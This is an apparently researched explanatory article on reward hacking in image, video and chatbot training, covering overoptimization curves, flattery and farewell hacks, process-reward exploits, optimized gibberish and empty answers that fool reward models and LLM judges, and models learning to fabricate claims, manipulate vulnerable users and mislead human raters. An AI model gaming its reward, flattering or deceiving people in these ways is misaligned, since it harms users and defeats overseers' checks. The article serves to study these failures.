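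PickScore and ImageReward are imperfect substitutes for human judges here. They belong to the same family of models as HPS and may share its errors. ImageReward, for instance, failed to prefer the clean picture in about a third of the pairs that Hong and colleagues assembled. A hack that exploits a shared error would raise all the scores. A falling PickScore is therefore good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a rising one is weaker evidence that people would like the pictures more. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare pictures, but acknowledge that this is too few for firm conclusions.

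### A frozen judge for video

A video generator can also raise its score by making videos that don't move. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the video generator Wan2.1 against a reward model that had learned from pairs of videos with known preferences. They froze the reward model before training the generator. Wan2.1 works on latents, compressed versions of videos that a decoder turns into pixels. The reward model scores the noisy latents directly to save computation.

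In one run they added an anchor, which kept training the generator on real videos at the same time:

| Step | Reward | Amount of motion | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

The motion figure is the percentage of test videos that VBench, a standard benchmark, counts as moving. Of the 72 test videos, the number counted as moving fell from 49 to 20. Subject consistency improved because an object in a nearly still video hardly changes from frame to frame. A developer who watched only the reward and consistency would therefore have seen steady progress.

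Without the anchor, the generator failed much faster. The reward reached about 0.95 within roughly 20 updates. The videos began to blur around step 15, showed grid-like artifacts by step 24, and collapsed by step 100.

Su and colleagues attribute the problem to the generator's videos drifting away from the reward model's training data. In the features that the reward model uses, generated and real videos formed almost separate groups, with only 1.3% of each video's nearest neighbours in the other group. The generated videos received uniformly high scores. Their remedy is to keep retraining the reward model on the generator's latest videos.

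Training against a frozen judge does not always reduce motion. In another run with a frozen judge, motion had barely changed after 500 steps, but imaging quality had dropped to 60.01. Su and colleagues also report that the reward showed no clear upward trend over 2,500 anchored updates.

### Between fooling images and chatbots

Most of these generators, like the fooling-image search, produce continuous outputs, so many tiny changes can add up to a high score, and a gradient can run from the score back to the picture. Su and colleagues think their generator failed so quickly partly because of this, and also because the path from the reward to the weights is short and there is no decoder in between.

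As in chatbot training, however, the score is optimized by adjusting the weights of a trained network. The network starts out producing realistic outputs, and training can change them only through weights shared across all prompts. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion this way to answer prompts such as "mouse" with pictures that the classifier ResNet-50 would label "cat". The animals mostly kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures. By contrast, when Shen and colleagues followed ResNet-50's gradient without a generator, they got unrecognizable patterns.

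This protection lasts only while the weights produce realistic pictures, and the unanchored video generator lost it within 100 updates. Janus-Pro is closer to a chatbot because it chooses discrete tokens that a decoder turns into a picture. It still learned to draw duplicated limbs, so reward hacking does not require continuous outputs, though they may speed it up.

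## How do language models overoptimize a reward model?

Optimizing a chatbot against a reward model usually improves its answers at first. Past a certain point, the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Gao and colleagues measured this pattern and fitted formulas to it. Later experiments have examined how overoptimization depends on the amount of preference data and on repeated rounds of training, and what the overoptimized answers look like.

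### A reward model in place of human raters

Paying people to compare answers at every point of the search would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters. This *gold* model, whose score defines the true objective in the experiment, had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early work on training chatbots with human preferences. It scored pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair counted as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and tested them on another 10,000.

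A chatbot with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the answers in most runs. Gao and colleagues optimized the answers using only the proxy's scores, through either best-of-n with up to 60,000 candidates or reinforcement learning. They then scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. They set the starting chatbot's average score to 0 and the standard deviation of the gold scores to 1.

One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 candidates, and an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris from 100. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 candidates, it picked a pothole, which got a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model therefore makes mistakes too, and scores on a single question vary erratically, so the smooth curve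 appears only in averages over many questions.

### How far best-of-n moves

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n comes from a short calculation. Rank all possible answers by proxy score, and let $u$ be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The winner of $n$ candidates falls below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so the winner's density is $nu^{n-1}$. Therefore

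$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

where the second term appears because the winner's average value of $\log u$ is $-1/n$.

This calculation treats the ranking as continuous, with no repeated answers. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. If a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.40 nats for n = 10 and grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. Long answers usually meet this condition, but a short one like "A sponge" could easily turn up several times among 60,000 candidates.

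### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues wrote the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have different values for the two methods. In both formulas, $\alpha$ represents the benefit of moving away from the starting chatbot, and $\beta$ represents the growing harm from moving further.

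Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the gold scores well in a new search with 60,000 candidates, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, though it rose roughly in proportion to $d$.

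Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n (these are invented values).

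| Candidates | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score would peak at about 147 candidates. Using 60,000 would take 400 times as much work and lose a third of the gain. The gold score would return to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million candidates.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since independent, normally distributed noise alone could not make the gold score fall. They therefore interpret $\beta$ mostly as a measure of the extremal effect, and the gap between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ as a measure of noise. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not vary the two effects separately.

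### What moves the peak

With a larger reward model, the gold score peaks higher and after more optimization. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for every size of proxy, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Small changes in $\beta$ have a large effect because $\beta$ appears in an exponent. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.20$ (also invented), the gold score peaks at 1.48, at 55 nats. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.18 raises the peak to 1.86 and moves it to 106 nats.

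More preference data also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

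The chatbot with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger chatbot therefore exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The KL penalty had a surprisingly limited effect. Gao and colleagues did most of their reinforcement-learning runs without one. When they added it, the chatbot reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but no higher gold score. The penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, much as early stopping would. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. As with image generators, a penalty that applies equally to every output seems to limit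 the damage mostly by limiting the optimization.

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n, but the two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. At first, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher.

### How much gain can a data set support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one by asking how much true reward $M$ comparisons can support, however well developers use them. In their model, every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With a KL budget of $K$ nats, the average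 gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The data limit exists because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers and give no information about any others. Only about $2pM$ of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt, and the best of $m$ normal draws is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average. The KL limit has the same form because picking the best of $m$ answers produces a KL divergence of about $\log m$ nats.

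Suppose that $\sigma = 1$ and $p = 0.01$. With 10,000 comparisons, the gain can't exceed 3.3, and a KL budget above 5.3 nats doesn't raise this limit. With a million comparisons, a hundred times as many, the limit rises by a little over a third, to 4.5, and a KL budget above 9.9 nats doesn't raise it further.

The theory limits how high the true reward can peak but doesn't explain why it then falls. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy, which scores each answer by its expected true reward given the data. Optimizing that proxy harder never lowers the average true reward, but real reward models extrapolate less reliably.

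In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the peak gold score with an $R^2$ of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ fitted badly. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted clearly better than $\log M$ when the labels contained no noise. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

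In these experiments, Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The data sets ranged from two prompts to 1,000, so the measured benefit may come partly from the variety of prompts. They also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool instead of training a chatbot, and used no human labels.

### Repeated rounds of feedback

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the optimized chatbot's answers, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of this *iterated RLHF* by assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances $d$ add up. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the final gold score is

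$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

Under these assumptions, the peak after $k$ rounds is $k$ times as far from the start and $k$ times as high as after one round, so each round adds as much as the first. Gao and colleagues did not test this and expected it to fail for large $k$.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that repeating RLHF reduces overoptimization, with diminishing returns. They ran four rounds with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, a chatbot of 410 million and proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL, as long as each round started again from the original chatbot. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization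 remained after the fourth.

The best method was to pool the comparisons from all rounds, train a new reward model on them and restart from the original chatbot. Continuing from the latest chatbot is closer to what Gao and colleagues assumed, but it worked worst. The chatbot overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. By then its answers varied too little for further training to improve them. The test is slightly unfair to the formula, because every round ran for 6,000 steps even if the gold score had already peaked. Stopping earlier might have left a chatbot that later rounds could still improve.

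Retraining the whole reward model at every iteration also takes a prohibitive amount of computation, according to Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*.

### What overoptimized answers look like

Reward models sometimes give high scores to nonsense, but an overoptimized chatbot often still writes readable text. Its answers may be too long, too flattering or too apologetic, and many of these habits start as mild preferences in the reward model.

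Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured such preferences by having a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. Four reward models, three chatbots acting as judges, and human raters then chose between the versions. On average, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models' choices differed from people's on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists, which people also liked. The chatbot judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

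Some of these preferences probably come from the data used to train the four reward models. When only one of two answers in that data used a list or similar structure, annotators picked it 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn from this to favor lists in general, even where prose would be clearer.

Training amplifies whatever the judge overrates. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a chatbot that wrote at length about Caribbean travel but left out the price comparison with Las Vegas that the user had asked for. The hacked replies in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) include overcautious refusals that begin with an apology. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model learned to list several possible replies in parentheses and to repeat recent lines of the conversation word for word. A reward based on length led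 to other hacks. All of these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge not used in training.

Meta measured a hack of this kind in a chatbot with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a reply with a heart. Users do this for about 0.1% of replies, often to end a conversation on a warm note. The reward model looked very good at first, because its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts across ten versions of the chatbot that had not trained on hearts directly.

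Han and colleagues then trained new versions on a mixture of helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The chatbot had begun to add lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In ordinary conversations, a goodbye and a heart often go together because the user is satisfied and ready to leave, but the chatbot could say goodbye without satisfying the user. The most visible change was a bubblier tone, so the farewells probably account for only part of the extra hearts. Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose, although helpfulness was also measured by a reward model.

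The reward model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, but the connection between hearts and useful answers weakened. Gao and colleagues could not observe this kind of failure because they treated the gold score as the truth.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and encourage their anger and doubts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this reward was probably one of several causes. Automated tests looked good, and the users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days.

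Habits can also spread beyond the setting where training rewards them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin" to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI checked, this reward favored answers containing either word over other answers to the same task. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions as in answers written with them. Some of the chatbot's answers then became training data for later models, which may have reinforced the habit.

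### Rewarding the steps of an argument

For mathematics, developers can use a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution instead of judging the whole answer. This might leave less room for style to affect the score. To test this, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult American high-school competition. They rewarded it using only the scores from one of two process reward models, and checked its final answers separately.

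With a reward model from the Skywork family, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. To find out what the reward model was responding to, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Rewording lowered the average reward from 0.641 to 0.472. The average before training was 0.246, so about 43% of the gain seems to have come from style. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but it doesn't show good reasoning, since nearly all the answers were still wrong.

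With a reward model from the Qwen family, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This reward model is designed to detect mistakes, and a solution's score was the score of its worst step, so a solution with no mathematics had no mistakes to lower its score.

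A model this small probably couldn't have raised its score much by solving AIME problems correctly, whatever reward it was trained on. A stronger model might have learned some mathematics before it found the shortcuts.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar divergence in a model that learns to judge answers by writing critiques of them. One part of its reward measured how well its critiques matched human critiques, and another depended on the outcome. When the matching score counted only how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A score that also penalized irrelevant points worked better at first, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques, and the matching reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The remedy was to tell the judge that scored the match to check for repeated arguments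 first.

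## Do reward models also give high scores to nonsense?

Reward models can give high scores to nonsense, but random nonsense scores badly, so finding the kind that scores well takes a search. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to produce gibberish that a leading reward model scored far above good answers. This experiment is the closest counterpart in language to the fooling images of 2014.

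### A search outside natural language

In ordinary RLHF, the fluent starting text and the KL penalty usually keep the policy from producing gibberish. Zhang and colleagues removed both. They dropped the KL penalty and added a fixed step that converts whatever the policy writes into a jumble of word fragments before the reward model scores it. The rest is standard reinforcement learning. The policy learns only from the reward model's scores, without access to its weights or gradients.

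They ran the search against two reward models from the Skywork family. One started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The other started from Alibaba's Qwen3. The policy trained on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and then wrote eight responses to each of 100 prompts from a different collection. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also scored GPT-5's answers and strings of random tokens. They tried two versions of the conversion step, A and B here:

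| Response | Llama-based: mean score | Beats GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based: mean score | Beats GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Optimized gibberish, A | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimized gibberish, B | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

With version B, all 800 responses to the Llama-based model outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The policy's response mixed repeated programming terms with scraps of several languages and scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63.

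Version B scores about 26 points higher than GPT-5 on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, taken literally, this gap implies that people would prefer GPT-5's answer about once in 260 billion comparisons. That is a far more extreme probability than AlexNet's 99.99% confidence in an unrecognizable image.

Before training, the same set-up averaged −18.15, which is worse than random tokens, and beat GPT-5's answer in 9 of 800 cases. The conversion step did not change, so the 62-point rise came entirely from changes to the policy.

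The score also rises unevenly over a response. With version A, the first 1,792 tokens scored about +7 on average on the Llama-based model, while the full 2,048 averaged more than +30. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the score depends on length. But cutting a response short also removes its ending, so the last tokens may matter as much as the length.

### Why unfamiliar text is not enough

Both reward models scored the random tokens far below GPT-5's answers, so they don't simply overrate anything unfamiliar, and only a small fraction of all possible gibberish must score high.

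For very short replies, researchers can check every possibility. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This was about 128,000 or 256,000 replies per model. A small model based on Google's Gemma 2 gave its highest scores to sensible replies such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence.

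Christian and colleagues then used gradients to search for longer replies to similar questions. The highest-scoring ones were often ungrammatical, but most still had a recognizable meaning, such as praise of love or a remark that the question is subjective. Strings of programming fragments scored lowest, at around −16, although the top-scoring gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found is full of similar fragments.

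Length may explain part of this difference. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{10{,}460}$ possible responses of 2,048 tokens, so a search has far more chances to find an error than it does with short replies. The two experiments also used different reward models and search methods, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

A reward model can resist one kind of search and still fail under another. Tiwari and colleagues also used gradients to find up to 100 tokens that would raise a process reward model's score when added to a flawed mathematical solution. The tokens raised a small Skywork model's average score from 0.237 to 0.954 and worked nearly as well on problems from another year's competition. A larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.287 to 0.352, and the Qwen model's score fell from 0.658 to 0.437. Yet the same Qwen model gave a perfect score to a single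 empty sentence after Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against it with reinforcement learning.

### What a benchmark rank measures

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether a reward model gives the highest score to the one good response out of four. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The Llama-based Skywork model scored 84.1, the best of any model tested, and the Qwen-based one scored 78.4. The Llama-based model still has the highest RewardBench 2 score in the comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026), so it is not an outdated target.

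The bad responses in the benchmark contain factual errors, break an instruction or miss the point of the question, but they are all ordinary text written by language models or people. A high benchmark score therefore shows that a reward model usually ranks ordinary responses correctly. It gives almost no information about the highest reward the model could give to any text, and the result of a long enough search depends on that maximum.

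The benchmark is much more useful for a short search. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. Best-of-16 moves at most 1.8 nats from the starting distribution, so the candidates are still ordinary responses.

The benchmark was much worse at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained chatbots with 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots, as long as the reward model and the chatbot had similar origins. When the two came from different base models, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the chatbot. Malik and colleagues call a good benchmark score a prerequisite for RLHF but "not sufficient".

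*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in reward models that write their verdicts as text. Models that reasoned before giving a verdict did better on a fixed test than models that gave only the verdict. But when the models supplied the reward for training a policy, the policies trained with the reasoning models usually scored worse on a separate gold model. Accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore an unreliable guide to how a reward model will perform even in normal training, and Zhang and colleagues' search went much further from ordinary text than normal training does.

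### Fooling images and gibberish side by side

Zhang and colleagues don't report testing their gibberish on human readers. They assume it is obviously gibberish, which seems fair for the examples they print. Nguyen and colleagues also relied on their own judgement when they called their images unrecognizable, but psychologists have since shown some of those images to people.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 of the CPPN images. For each image, people saw the classifier's label and a label taken at random from another image, and guessed which one the classifier had chosen. They guessed correctly 74% of the time, against 50% by chance, so the images were not entirely meaningless to them.

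Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement when people had more labels to choose from. With all 48 labels on offer, people matched the classifier on about 10% of the images, where chance would give 2%. In a new experiment where all four labels on offer fitted an image's visible colours and shapes, agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. A few images did show the right object, including one of a chain-link fence. "Unrecognizable" is therefore accurate for most of the fooling images, but not all.

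| Part | Fooling images | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Image classifiers with fixed weights; confidence cannot exceed 100% | Reward models with fixed weights; the score has no set maximum |
| Search | Mutation and selection using only the score, or gradient ascent | Reinforcement learning using only the score |
| Reference distribution | Noise, simple patterns or the average photograph | Text that a conversion step has stripped of meaning; no KL penalty |
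| Human check | None in 2014; later studies found weak agreement with the classifier | None |

The result for language is more extreme because reward scores have no maximum. On average, the gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers by 7 to 26 points, much as the CLIP images outscored real paintings.

The policy trained against a reward model could produce high-scoring gibberish for prompts it had never seen, whereas evolution found a separate image for each class. Zhang and colleagues trained a new policy for each reward model and do not report whether gibberish that scores highly on one also scores highly on the other. This would be worth testing, because the twin AlexNets often shared errors.

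### Judges that accept empty answers

Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges, giving them written instructions and asking for a verdict. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant answer to every question, on three benchmarks that use such judges. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 judge preferred this answer to GPT-4's real answer 86.5% of the time, after a correction for length. The null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, roughly matching or beating the best real chatbots of the time.

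Fixed answers containing only a request for a high mark won less than 1% of the time. The successful answer imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so the judge treated part of the answer as the task. A version that Zheng and colleagues wrote by hand won 76.8% of the time, and an automated search raised the win rate further. Human design therefore contributed more to this failure than to the gibberish.

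Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered another failure by accident while training a policy to solve problems. A language model judged each solution by comparing it to the correct answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Solution", but the judge kept marking them correct. Ordinary training can easily reach these openings, unlike gibberish, because a policy that already begins its solutions this way only has to stop early.

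Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such empty answers, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted them 80.6% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote did not reliably lower these rates, and it raised one small Qwen model's rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Training a specialized judge worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 graded answers and added 20,000 that consisted only of a solution's first sentence, all marked wrong. A small Qwen model trained on this mixture accepted empty answers 0.1% of the time and still agreed closely with human graders. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary graded answers, since an earlier judge trained on those alone accepted empty answers 1.1% of the time. These rates cover only ten known tricks, and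 a policy trained against the new judge might find others, as a new search did after researchers patched CLIP.

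## Where does the comparison with language models break down?

A chatbot in training is harder to push into nonsense than an image whose pixels can take any value, because it starts out writing fluent text and training usually penalizes it for straying from that. The errors it does learn can be harder to notice, since they may persuade the people who check its answers.

### Starting from fluent text

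A search for a fooling image can end at any combination of pixel values. In RLHF, by contrast, the policy starts as a model that already writes well, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats staying close to a reference model as part of the method.

A KL penalty can rule out gibberish but still allow flattery. Under the best policy for a KL-penalized reward, a gap of $\Delta r$ between the rewards of two responses multiplies their relative probability under the reference model by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. Suppose that the reference model's log-probability for a gibberish response is 1,000 nats lower than for a good answer, or 10 nats for each of 100 tokens. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gibberish would need 100 more points of reward to become as likely as the good answer. A flattering version of the answer might be only 5 nats less likely than the plain one, so it would need only half a point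 more to become as likely.

The penalty is therefore much better at excluding gibberish than flattery. To get high-scoring gibberish, Zhang and colleagues had to drop the penalty and scramble the policy's text, and they note that reward hacking usually stays within meaningful language. This makes overoptimization safer in language models, but the remaining errors appear in readable text.

### One policy for every prompt

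Evolution kept a separate image for each class, so an image could exploit a quirk that helped with no other class. A policy uses the same weights for every prompt, and a trick that works on only one prompt adds almost nothing to the average reward. Training therefore favors tricks that work on many prompts, such as writing longer answers. *AutoRule* (2025) cites an experiment in which rewarding a chatbot for length alone gave results comparable to using a learned reward model.

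Sharing weights filters out many accidental errors, but those that remain spread further than any fooling image does. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, and the reward was the increase in a simulated juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. Against a juror whose belief started at 10%, the models went from about one fabricated claim per trial to more than six within 100 training steps. They also fabricated more when they played a nutritionist or someone selling a house, roles they had not been trained on.

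A policy can also learn a trick it uses on only a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would see about two with vulnerable users, and could easily take them for isolated failures. Bad behavior in a widely used policy is more dangerous than a fooling image, which does harm only where someone shows it to a classifier.

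### Sampled words instead of pixel gradients

Gradient ascent on an image can combine thousands of changes, each too small to see. Tokens are discrete, so text can't be changed in such small steps, and in ordinary reinforcement learning the policy gets a score only after writing a whole response. Training can therefore reinforce only the tricks that appear in sampled responses. A trick that the starting policy uses once in 10,000 responses will appear about ten times in 100,000 samples, but one that it uses once in a trillion will probably never appear.

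An experiment on political persuasion suggests that a lack of variety limits the search. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for political positions with 76,977 people in Britain. In some conversations, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one that a reward model predicted would be most persuasive. With open Llama models, this moved people's opinions by an extra 2.3 percentage points, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. With commercial models, the extra shift in opinion was only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, which would leave the reward model less to choose from.

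The inaccurate claims may have been a side effect of making more factual claims. Telling a Llama model to use fabricated information made its claims less accurate but did not make it significantly more persuasive.

Sampling makes optimization safer for language models by slowing the search, but a long search can still exploit the proxy. The policy that learned to write high-scoring gibberish received only scores for sampled text.

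### Scores without a maximum

Overoptimization is more dangerous in language models because most reward models' scores, unlike a classifier's confidence, have no upper limit and can therefore outweigh any KL penalty.

But capping the reward does not make it accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write programs, with a reward of 1 if a program passed two simple tests and 0 otherwise. The model still learned to write wrong programs that passed simple tests. The reward for the Old Bailey prosecutors was bounded too, since a juror's belief can't rise above 100%.

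### When the person checking is also a proxy

Anyone can see that static is not a lion. The true objective in that case is a picture that people would call a lion, so people's judgement determines whether a picture meets it. In many language tasks the true objective is a correct answer, and a person's approval is only evidence of correctness. The reward model imitates human raters, so if it shares their mistakes, a policy can raise both the reward and human approval without becoming more accurate.

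Wen and colleagues tested for this by having people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. They sampled 250 programming problems and 250 questions about long passages. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 raters for this task, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long and would take most people well over ten minutes to read. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each one and the option to run their own tests. In both tasks, raters earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

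For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
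| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

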